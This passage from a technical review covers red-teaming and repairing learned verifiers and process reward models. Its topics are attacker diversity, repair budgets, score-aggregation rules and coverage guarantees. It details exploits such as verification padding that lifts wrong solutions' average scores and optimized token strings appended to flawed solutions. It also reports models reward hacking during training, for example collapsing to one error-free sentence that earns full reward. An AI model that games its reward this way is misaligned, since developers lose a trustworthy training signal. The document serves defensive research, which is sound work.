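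Adding variety sometimes means giving up only a little attack strength. Late in Tava's co-trained run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the rest 52%. Suppose an attacker uses that opening for all of its 1,000 attempts. Switching half of them to the rarer openings would cut the expected successes from 620 to 570, if the rarer attacks kept working at the same rate. Losing those 50 successes is worthwhile if the rarer attacks exploit a second weakness, but not if they only reword the common attack. Splitting training among more adversaries can also weaken each one, which may be why Vinitsky and colleagues' one-legged robot did best with three adversaries rather than more.

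### Three hundred repair examples

Suppose the developers of the four-weakness verifier can afford 300 repair examples. Closing a weakness takes 100 examples, and fewer than 100 do nothing.

If all 300 examples are attacks on A, the repair closes A and leaves a worst case of 0.6. An even split does worse, because 75 examples are too few to close any weakness and the worst case stays at 0.9. The best plan is 100 examples each for A, B and C, which leaves only D, at 0.1. That plan is varied, but developers would have to know how strong the attacks are to know to leave out D. If they closed three of the four weaknesses at random, the worst case would average 0.475.

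This ranking assumes that training on one weakness doesn't help with the others. Suppose instead that each example also counts as a fraction $k$ of an example for every other weakness. The even split gives each weakness the equivalent of $75 + 225k$ examples, which reaches 100 when $k$ is 1/9. Under the other two plans, a weakness with no examples of its own gets the equivalent of $300k$, which reaches 100 only when $k$ is 1/3.

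| Carry-over between weaknesses | All 300 on A | 75 on each | 100 each on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 11% to 33% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Above 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With moderate carry-over, the even split goes from worst to best. With a lot of carry-over, one strong kind of attack is enough. The two kinds of word edit that Tamber and colleagues tried on reward models might belong in the bottom row, because repairing one gave about 74% of the same benefit against the other. Misapplied theorems and missing cases could easily belong in the top row.

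The ranking also depends on repairs being all or nothing. If each example instead removed 1% of a weakness's original severity, the even split would leave a worst case of 0.225, better than the 0.6 left by using every example on A.

### Adding a reward for variety

The simplest way to set the balance is to add a variety term with a weight $w$ to the attacker's reward. With $s_i$ as the severity of weakness $i$ and $p_i$ as the share of attacks that exploit it, an attacker could maximise

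$$\sum_i p_i s_i + w\Big(1 - \sum_i p_i^2\Big)$$

The second part is the Gini–Simpson index. At the best mix, $s_i - 2wp_i$ is the same for every weakness the attacker uses. If the developers take their 300 examples in the proportions the attacker produces, and there is no carry-over, the results are:

| Weight on variety | Examples on A, B, C, D | Worst case left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 300, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 |
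| 0.5 | 190, 100, 10, 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 139, 94, 49, 19 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 96, 81, 66, 56 | 0.9 |

A small weight on the variety term changes nothing, and a large one spreads the examples too thinly. No weight gets the worst case down to 0.1, because the attacker always produces more attacks on A than on C. These results are optimistic, since the variety term here counts weaknesses, while variety terms used in practice compare texts.

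The right weight is hard to find and doesn't carry over between set-ups. *DiveR-CT* retests Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards on a small GPT-2 chat model. Cutting the weight on success from 1.0 to 0.4 lowered the success rate from 87% to 69%, and a weight of 0.3 lowered it to 44%. With the weight still at 0.4, comparing each attack only with its nearest neighbours gave a success rate of 48% instead of 69%. Against two Llama chat models with more safety training, the default weight of 1.0 gave a much lower success rate than against GPT-2.

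When variety gets too much weight, the attacker's success rate falls while its diversity score rises, and its attacks often contain gibberish or padding. Too little weight is harder to notice if developers track only success, because an attacker can keep improving while its attacks become less varied, as Tava's attacker did.

How variety is rewarded also matters. Padmakumar and colleagues, who had mixed results, rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set written by the untrained model. An attacker could keep earning that reward by repeating one attack unlike any in the set. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the rewards for success and variety, which gives the attacker very little to learn from before its first success.

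### Setting a minimum strength

*DiveR-CT* replaces the fixed weight with a minimum. It treats attacks with toxicity scores of 0.83 and 0.96 as about equally useful, partly because the classifier isn't accurate enough for the difference to mean much. The attacker therefore only has to reach a minimum average score $d$, and otherwise maximises variety:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[V(y)\big] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[s(y)] - d\big)$$

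Here $s(y)$ is the toxicity score of the chat model's reply to attack $y$, and $V(y)$ combines the novelty rewards, a bonus for unpredictable writing and the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. During training, the multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average score is below $d$, which pushes the attacker towards success, and falls once the average is above $d$. A second minimum, enforced the same way, keeps the attacks readable.

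In the four-weakness example, a minimum on average severity produces the same mixes as the weighted sum. Any minimum from 0.72 to 0.80 leaves a worst case of 0.3. An almost even split (84, 78, 71 and 67 examples) meets a minimum of 0.5 but closes none of the weaknesses. A minimum is more practical than a weight because developers choose the level of success directly, instead of having to discover what a given weight does.

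#### Variety at matched success rates

The researchers trained a GPT-2 attacker against a frozen copy of the same model. They averaged results over three runs per setting, with 512,000 attacks in each run. They tuned the weight in Hong and colleagues' method so that both methods succeeded about equally often at each level. Higher numbers in the table mean more variety. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct meanings among the successful attacks, relative to the size of the collection.

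| Method | Success rate | Word variety | Cosine distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.010 |
| Novelty rewards, weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.110 |
| Novelty rewards, weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.084 |
| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.123 |
| Novelty rewards, weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.083 |
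| DiveR-CT, minimum 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.128 |

Going from plain reinforcement learning to DiveR-CT's strictest setting lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points and produced nearly all of the gain in cosine distance. Giving up another 18 points added a modest amount of variety, and giving up 20 more added almost none. On these measures, there was little reason to go below a success rate of about 70%.

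DiveR-CT was more varied than the novelty rewards at every level, most clearly on the Vendi score. Part of the gain came from its nearest-neighbour comparison, but the minimum alone raised the Vendi score from 0.084 to 0.117 at the middle level, even with the older comparison against all past attacks. In theory a fixed weight could produce the same mix, so the benefit presumably comes from how training unfolds. The average score kept rising above the minimum and falling below it, and the researchers suggest that these swings help the attacker leave a topic and find new ones.

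Optimising for a high score also made the attacks more specific to the classifier used in training. When the researchers rescored every attack with a second classifier not used in training, it counted far fewer of plain reinforcement learning's attacks as successful than the first had. It also counted more of DiveR-CT's attacks as successful than of the novelty-reward attacker's at each level. Neither classifier is reliable, though. One of the printed successes against a Llama model is a request to demoralise evil zombies with sarcasm, and the reply got a toxicity score of 99%.

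#### Does the extra variety improve the repair?

They then retrained the chat model on ordinary instructions mixed with refusals of each method's successful attacks, using the middle setting for DiveR-CT and for the novelty rewards. Training on refusals of DiveR-CT's attacks made the model most resistant to three public collections of harmful requests. The novelty-reward attacks came second and those from plain reinforcement learning came last, despite having the highest success rate.

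The first two methods had almost the same success rate (68.6% and 69.2%), so comparing them is close to a test of variety at fixed strength. The results suggest that giving up 20 percentage points of attack success for variety was worthwhile here. But the defender was a very small chat model, the test requests were fixed in advance, and the researchers didn't measure refusals of harmless requests.

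Developers can tell from $\lambda$ whether they have set the minimum badly. If the minimum is too high, $\lambda$ will stay at its cap while the average score stays below the minimum, and the attacker will behave much like one trained only for success. In the run the researchers plot, $\lambda$ reached the cap early but came down after about 200 steps. If the minimum is too low, $\lambda$ will stay near zero and the attacks will be varied but weak.

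### Temperatures, quotas and the worst attacks

A GFlowNet samples attacks in proportion to $s^{1/\beta}$, so the temperature $\beta$ sets the balance between attack strength and variety. With one possible attack per weakness and $\beta = 1$, the 300 examples would divide into 142, 95, 47 and 16, which closes only A. Lower temperatures move examples from the other weaknesses to A, and high temperatures bring the division close to the even split. No temperature in this example closes more than one weakness.

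Lee and colleagues added their second training stage because too low a temperature reduces variety and too high a temperature reduces success. That stage applies a minimum to each attack, whereas DiveR-CT applies its minimum to the average. In the example, a minimum of 0.3 per attack leaves A, B and C with 100 examples each, which is the best plan. A minimum of 0.7 leaves only A, and a minimum of 0.05 brings back the even split.

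Developers can also take a fixed number of attacks from each cell of a quality-diversity archive. Ideally, they would take 100 for each of the three most serious weaknesses, but cells rarely match weaknesses, and a fine grid quickly uses up the budget. On a 10×10 grid, 300 examples allow only three per cell. If the quota is too small, a new search after the repair will find exploits in most of the same cells. Cells that are too broad will look safe after the repair even though other kinds of attack within them still work.

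Another option is to train only on the worst fraction of attacks, meaning those that fool the verifier most. If the collection has 100 attacks on each of the four weaknesses, keeping the worst 75% again gives the best plan, while keeping the worst 25% fixes only weakness A. But if 330 of the 400 attacks exploit A, the worst 75% will all be attacks on A. Selecting by strength can't add variety that the collection lacks. Labelling mistakes also do the most damage among the most extreme attacks, because a good verifier will give a high score to correct work that someone mislabelled as wrong. Signs of this include correct solutions among the selected attacks and a repaired verifier that accepts less correct work.

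Weaker attacks can be useful for training too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist malicious instructions hidden in web pages, emails and other data. The researchers ranked attacks by success rate, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It learned to resist more than half of the attacks in this test and in others that used unfamiliar tasks. But the same attacker wrote both halves, and the paper doesn't report results for a copy trained on the stronger half, which might have done better.

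### What is the verifier for?

If developers will train a model against the verifier, the worst open weakness matters most, because training can turn a rare exploit into a common one. If the verifier only screens ordinary work, the frequency of each error matters as well. With invented frequencies:

| Weakness | Severity | Share of ordinary wrong work | Severity × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2% | 0.018 |
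| B | 0.6 | 8% | 0.048 |
| C | 0.3 | 30% | 0.090 |
| D | 0.1 | 60% | 0.060 |

Closing A, B and C leaves a worst case of 0.1 and an average overrating of 0.060. Closing B, C and D cuts the average to 0.018 but leaves a worst case of 0.9. The second plan's lower average makes it more than three times better for screening ordinary work, but its worst case makes it a terrible choice before reinforcement learning.

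Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove a bound that fits the screening case. Let $f_c$ be how often attacks from cell $c$ occur, $g(c)$ the severity of that cell before the repair, and $R$ the set of repaired cells. If every repaired cell now has a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, the average severity after the repair is at most

$$\varepsilon\sum_{c \in R} f_c + \sum_{c \notin R} f_c\,\big(g(c) + \zeta_c\big)$$

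where $\zeta_c$ is any harm the repair did to cell $c$. With perfect repairs and no harm to other cells, this gives 0.060 and 0.018 for the two plans. The bound is only as good as the frequencies, which reinforcement learning would change.

Picking the best of several answers lies between these two uses. Suppose a model can't solve a problem and 2% of its wrong answers exploit A. The chance that at least one of eight answers exploits A is $1 - 0.98^8$, or about 15%. With 100 answers, the chance rises to 87%, and the verifier will probably rank an answer that exploits A first. Rare but severe weaknesses therefore matter more to a developer who plans to sample more answers.

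Even under reinforcement learning, a model may not exploit the worst weakness first. By Lyu and colleagues' measure of exposure, C would probably spread first here. A short training run might never reach A, but a long one could, especially after a repair removed the easier exploits.

### Equal strength, unequal variety

Some recent experiments suggest that developers don't always have to give up attack strength to get variety. Stable-GFlowNet found far more unique attacks than the older GFlowNet at about the same success rate. Kwon and colleagues tested the method by adding its parts one at a time. Comparing attacks in pairs lowered the success rate by about three percentage points, to 82.9%, but filtering out noisy comparisons then raised it to 92.2%. Both changes increased variety.

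Wallace and colleagues got varied attacks by training their attacker against many defenders with different weaknesses. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Using many defenders encouraged it to find attacks that worked on each one, without any reward for novelty. When they replayed the attacks found against one of nine models on the other eight, the attacks didn't always work. Developers of a verifier could try the same method, using several differently trained versions of the verifier as defenders.

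In the best recent evidence, from Kwon and colleagues' chat models and He and colleagues' tool-using agents, training against the more varied of two similarly successful attackers produced the better defence. Strength still mattered, since training on the older GFlowNet's narrow but effective attacks protected better against Stable-GFlowNet than training on more varied attacks from weaker methods.

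No experiment seems to have tested this trade-off on a learned verifier. The closest is by Shihab and Afrin, who repaired a process reward model with equal numbers of attacks chosen in different ways. Choosing only the strongest attacks left 2 of 54 test problems exploitable, as did choosing at random, while choosing from a quality-diversity archive left 2 to 4. But every successful attack available for the repair worked the same way, by adding reassuring checks around a wrong answer, so the comparison couldn't test whether covering a second weakness is worth using weaker attacks.

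## What happened when a quality-diversity archive was used to repair a verifier?

Only Shihab and Afrin seem to have collected attacks on a learned verifier in a quality-diversity archive, retrained the verifier on them and then attacked it again. The repair worked fairly well, but almost all the attacks the search found probably exploited the same weakness in how step scores are combined into a single score.

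### Wrong solutions that score higher than correct ones

The main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. Shihab and Afrin took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and edited them. They counted an edit as an exploit if it made the final answer wrong and still raised the solution's score. With $S(x)$ as the score of the correct solution and $S(x')$ as the score of the edited one, the gain is

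$$\text{gain} = \begin{cases} \max\big(S(x') - S(x),\ 0\big) & \text{if the final answer of } x' \text{ is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program checks the final answers, so the labels don't depend on another model's judgement. The definition of an exploit misses some serious verifier errors, though. A wrong solution that scores 0.90 isn't an exploit if the correct original scored 0.91. The definition also counts trivial errors, because any rise in score is enough. Of the 107 problems attacked, 16.8% had an exploit, but only 8.4% had one with a gain above 0.05, and 2.8% had one above 0.2.

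The archive is a 5×5 grid. One descriptor is the kind of edit:

- **Confident conclusion:** gives a wrong final answer and adds confident but unsupported closing remarks.
- **Verification padding:** adds steps that appear to check the wrong answer.
- **Authoritative wording:** surrounds the wrong answer with formal mathematical language.
- **Nearby number:** changes the final answer to a nearby value and leaves the rest alone.
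- **Repetition:** states the wrong answer several times.

The other descriptor has five levels, which measure how much text the edit adds or, for nearby-number edits, how far the answer moves. For each problem, the program tried one edit of each kind and then made 40 more attempts with the MAP-Elites algorithm, changing either the kind of a stored edit or its level. Of the 4,815 attempts, 44 were exploits. They fell in 10 of the 25 cells, and the largest gain was 0.294.

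### How padding raises an average

In these attacks, the solution's score was the average of its step scores, so the formula that Shihab and colleagues used for harmless padding applies. Adding $m$ steps with an average score of $\bar u$ to $k$ steps with an average of $\bar r$ changes the score by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u - \bar r)$$

If five steps average 0.80 and the attacker adds five that average 0.95, the score rises by $0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.075$.

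An exploit must also contain a wrong answer, which should cost at least one of the original steps some of its score. If that step loses $\delta$, the change becomes

$$\frac{m(\bar u - \bar r) - \delta}{k+m}$$

If the score of the step with the wrong answer drops from 0.80 to 0.50, the solution's score still rises by $(0.75 - 0.30)/10 = 0.045$. Even if the step's score drops to 0.10, the solution's score rises by 0.005. The verifier can therefore give a wrong step a very low score and still score the wrong solution above the correct one.

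Shihab and Afrin at first thought the added text had to be deceptive. To test this, they replaced the five kinds of edit with mechanical ones, each of which added 2 to the final number. Three also damaged the working, by changing an intermediate number, dropping a step or swapping the numbers in a calculation. The other two added empty filler or restated the goal. The mechanical edits produced 47 exploits, all from the two that added padding, so fake checks weren't needed to fool the verifier.

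On a second process reward model, from the RLHFlow project, the search found 645 exploits and filled all 25 cells, but the largest gain was only 0.005. These exploits hardly matter in practice, yet the model would look far more vulnerable than Qwen's if judged by the number of exploits or the share of cells filled.

### Would the lowest step score be safer?

A developer can also score a solution by its worst step, as Chi and Wang did. Adding steps can lower this score but never raise it. When Shihab and Afrin attacked Qwen's model under this rule, they found one exploit instead of 44. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the number fell only from 41 to 19, but the largest gain fell from 0.232 to 0.020.

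Some exploits survive because using the minimum step score is only certain to block edits that add steps without changing existing ones. The edits in these exploits also rewrite the final answer, which can raise the minimum if the verifier had scored that step lowest. The minimum is also no safer than an average when the verifier gives every step of a wrong argument a high score.

Models learn to pad their solutions even when nobody tells them to attack the verifier. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the average step score supplied 40% of the reward, the number of steps rose steadily during training as models split simple operations into needless sub-steps. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) directly compared using the average step score with using the minimum, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical exam questions with a medical process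 reward model. With the average, the reward approached its maximum of 1 while accuracy ended 0.9 percentage points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points. That is a large difference for a one-line change to the reward, although it comes from one model and one set of questions.

Using the minimum step score as the reward can still fail completely. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used the lowest step score from the same Qwen verifier as the only reward for a small model learning competition mathematics. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model had learned to write only one sentence, announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the verifier did not give it a low score.

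Shihab and Afrin's search could not have recorded this exploit, because it discards any edit that leaves no final answer the program can read. Fan and colleagues blocked the exploit by giving no reward to responses without a readable answer. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for token strings that would raise the Qwen verifier's score for flawed solutions, but the best 100-token strings lowered the average score on new problems from 0.287 to 0.245. The minimum therefore looked safe under this kind of attack, even though another kind broke it within 100 steps.

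*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from training models with a different process reward model. When the scores for each reasoning step were added up, training collapsed after 25 training steps. A version that gave nearly all the weight to the lowest score was stable for more than 200 training steps and raised average accuracy from 39.5% to 49.3%. At training step 270, however, the model began giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as a thank-you. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised accuracy to 53.3%.

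*VersaPRM* (2025) also defines a third rule, which uses only the last step's score. This seems riskier, because an attacker who can add a step at the end chooses the only step whose score is used. Tiwari and colleagues placed optimised strings after flawed solutions and scored them this way with two verifiers from the Skywork series. On new problems, the smaller verifier's average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924, while the larger one's barely changed.

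Using the minimum also penalizes correct solutions. If a verifier wrongly gives a low score to 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will mark down about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 33% of correct twenty-step ones. This would push a model in training toward writing fewer steps, and both of the collapsed models moved in that direction.

### Random search filled more cells

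Shihab and Afrin also compared the archive method with other searches, giving each method 45 attempts per problem. Random edits and an exhaustive search of the grid each found exploits in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for the archive method. A search that kept only the strongest attack found exploits in 12% of the cells (three).

The grid was too small to need a clever search. With 45 attempts, an exhaustive search can try all 25 cells with 20 left over, while the archive method spends some attempts on cells it has already visited. Stepping stones can't help as they did in Rainbow Teaming, because the program can write any of the 25 types of edit directly.

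In a second comparison on about half the problems, the single-objective search again filled the fewest cells (18%, against 40% to 48% for the others). Its best attack on each problem had an average gain of 0.009, compared with 0.021 to 0.024 for the others. Searching only for strength thus produced attacks that were weaker as well as less varied. But random edits did about as well as the archive, so this supports trying many kinds of edit more than it supports keeping an archive.

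### The repair and the new attack

For the main repair experiment, Shihab and Afrin used 53 problems to find attacks and kept the other 54 for testing. They fixed their main measures before seeing the results. With $A$ as the set of exploits found, they trained the verifier to minimise

$$L_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\lambda}{|A|}\sum_{(x,\,x') \in A} \max\big(S(x') - S(x) + 0.10,\ 0\big)$$

The first term keeps the scores of ordinary solutions close to their old values. The second term penalizes the verifier until each exploit scores at least 0.10 below the correct solution it came from. If the correct solution scores 0.80 and the padded wrong one scores 0.845, the penalty is 0.145.

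They then ran a new search against the repaired verifier, with the same budget as before the repair. They repeated the experiment with attacks from the other searches and once with no attacks. The table gives the result of each training run. Ranking accuracy is the chance that a correct solution outscores a corrupted one.

| Attacks used in the repair | Problems exploited, of 54 | Average gain | Ranking accuracy |
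|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 8 | 0.021 | 0.884 |
| Archive | 2, 3 and 4 | 0.006–0.009 | 0.915–0.935 |
| Random | 2 and 2 | 0.004–0.005 | 0.937–0.938 |
| Exhaustive | 2 and 2 | 0.004–0.005 | 0.938–0.939 |
| Strongest only | 2 and 2 | 0.005 | 0.941–0.949 |
| None (ordinary solutions only) | 8 and 8 | 0.021 | 0.884 |

Training on the archive's attacks cut the number of exploited problems by at least half. The largest gain from an attack fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half the original. These results are a better guide than those of an earlier repair, whose before-and-after comparison didn't use matched problems. The earlier repair used a simpler training objective that only pushed down the scores of exploits, and the next search found one exploit instead of 44, with a gain of 0.001.

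The other three sets of attacks did at least as well as the archive's, apparently with fewer examples. Each set could contain up to 20 attacks, but only the archive's had 20, while the others had 13. The results differed by only one or two problems, which is too few to show that the archive was worse, though it clearly wasn't much better.

The repaired verifiers gave higher scores to both correct and corrupted solutions, so greater strictness doesn't explain the improvement. Their scores also became slightly less accurate as probabilities. Because scores rose, a developer who accepts any solution above a fixed score could accept more wrong ones. The improvement wouldn't reveal this problem, because the measure only compares each corrupted solution with the correct one it came from.

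Two of the checks are less informative than they look. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed none of the measures, probably because the verifier was learning to reproduce scores it already gave, so that run can't rule out a general effect of retraining. Shihab and Afrin also tested whether the verifier would rank a correct solution above three corrupted versions of it. It always did, before and after the repair, but none of the corrupted versions used verification padding.

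### Why this hardly tests variety

All 20 exploits that the archive supplied for the repair used verification padding. The experiment is therefore some evidence that varying the amount of padding adds little, but almost none about the effect of varying the weakness exploited.

Shihab and Afrin planned to test whether a repair carries over to a kind of edit left out of training, but holding out verification padding left no exploits to train on. They also reworded the edits to see whether the repair depended on exact phrases. The reworded edits worked on only 2 of the 54 problems before the repair and on none or one afterwards, so this test could show little.

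The larger search over all 107 problems had filled ten cells. Each kind of edit has only five cells, so at least two kinds must have worked. They may still exploit the same weakness, because confident conclusions and repeated answers also add text, and any added step that scores above the average raises it. Among the mechanical edits, only padding raised the score, which also suggests a shared weakness. An archive with ten full cells could easily contain ten attacks that look different but exploit the same weakness.

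Retraining also leaves the averaging rule in place. The verifier can learn to give low scores to padding it recognises, but filler that still scores above the average will raise the overall score. This may be why the worst attack lost less than half its strength. Switching to the minimum removed all but one of the 44 exploits without any training, though it makes one-sentence answers a possible exploit. Shihab and Afrin did not try the two repairs together.

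### What coverage guarantees

The study's more lasting contribution may be its mathematics, which separates three meanings of "coverage". A cell can be visited, meaning the search tried at least one attack there, or it can hold an exploit. Coverage supports a guarantee only in the third sense, where the cell is repaired, meaning that no attack in it has a severity above some small limit $\varepsilon$.

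Let $\rho$ be the share of cells that are repaired and $U$ the largest severity in the rest, and suppose the repair did no harm elsewhere. Then

$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U, \qquad \text{share of cells above } \varepsilon \le 1 - \rho$$

$$\text{worst case} \le \max(\varepsilon,\ U)$$

The share $\rho$ appears in the first two bounds but not in the third. If each weakness of the four-weakness verifier has its own cell, repairing B, C and D gives 75% coverage but leaves the worst case at 0.9, whereas repairing only A gives 25% coverage and lowers the worst case to 0.6.

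Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing 90% of the cells need not lower the worst case at all. If every cell is equally severe, repairing all but one leaves the worst case unchanged, so no formula that uses only the share of repaired cells can guarantee any reduction.

They illustrated this with a simulated grid of 576 cells, scaled so that the worst cell had a severity of 1. A few regions were severe and most were nearly harmless. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and the simulation then lowered the severity to 0.017 in every cell MAP-Elites had reached.

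| Attempts | Cells repaired | Worst case left |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55% to 82% did not improve the worst case. At 96% coverage, a developer who assumed that the worst case shrinks in proportion to the unrepaired share would expect about 0.06, but the actual figure was ten times that. The simulation assumes that each repair succeeds, so it illustrates the theorem but provides no evidence about how well retraining works.

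With a real verifier, it is also hard to know whether a cell has been repaired. The new attack on the repaired verifier made 45 attempts on each of 54 problems, or about 97 per cell if evenly spread. An exploit that turns up in 1% of attempts would escape 97 independent attempts 38% of the time. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it takes 299 attempts to get the chance of missing such an exploit below 5%. Detecting rarer exploits takes proportionally more attempts, and a model in training might make millions.

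### What a worst-case guarantee would need

Shihab and Afrin also prove a bound on the worst case, but it needs two further assumptions. The first is that similar attacks have similar severities, so that severity changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between two attacks. The second is that every possible attack lies within some distance $r$ of one that the developers have tested. If no tested attack has a severity above $\varepsilon$, then

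$$\text{worst case} \le \varepsilon + L\,r$$

The bound holds because every attack is within $r$ of a tested attack with severity at most $\varepsilon$, and severity can increase by at most $L\,r$ over that distance.

They tried the formula on their own grid with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $L = 0.46$, the steepest change they had observed. They set the distance between two different kinds of edit at 1 or more. Testing 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells gave the same bound, $0.02 + 0.46 \times 1 = 0.48$, because at least one kind of edit was always one unit away from every tested cell. The bound fell to 0.02 only when they tested all 25.

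They present these figures as an illustration, not a guarantee, because their distance compares cells. Two attacks in the same cell are at distance zero, so they should be equally severe. But the same type of padding raised the score on some problems and did nothing on most. No finite $L$ can account for this difference, so a guarantee needs a distance between complete texts, including the problem.

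#### Distances between texts

Such a distance is hard to find because changing one digit can make a proof wrong, while rewriting every sentence can leave it correct. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a practical and meaningful notion of "nearby" for text as an open problem.

If the distance between two texts is the number of characters that differ, $L = 1$ always works, because severities lie between 0 and 1 and different texts are at least one edit apart. The bound is then $\varepsilon + r$. Unless the developers have tested every possible attack, $r$ is at least 1, so the bound rules nothing out, since severities can't exceed 1. A useful guarantee needs a much smaller $L$ or a vast number of tests. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ ways to insert ten tokens at a single point, although most would be nonsense.

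Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained small text classifiers to have a low $L$ for character edits. On a news dataset, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.8% of the texts under any single edit, and for 13.9% under any two edits. Both guarantees cover far fewer edits than inserting one sentence of padding, which takes dozens.

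Using distance inside the model raises a different problem. Language models turn text into vectors and process them with attention, which lets each token draw on the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard attention has no finite $L$ over all possible vectors. Within a restricted region, $L$ has a finite bound, but according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), this bound grows with the length of the text, so it is larger for solutions with many steps.

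Kezins and colleagues checked only the last layer of three classifiers that detect toxic text. They drew boxes around the internal vectors of known toxic examples and calculated the lowest score anywhere in each box. Each classifier would let through some points in its boxes. The team could not turn those points back into text, so they don't know whether any real input would produce them, and the method gives developers no examples to use in a repair.
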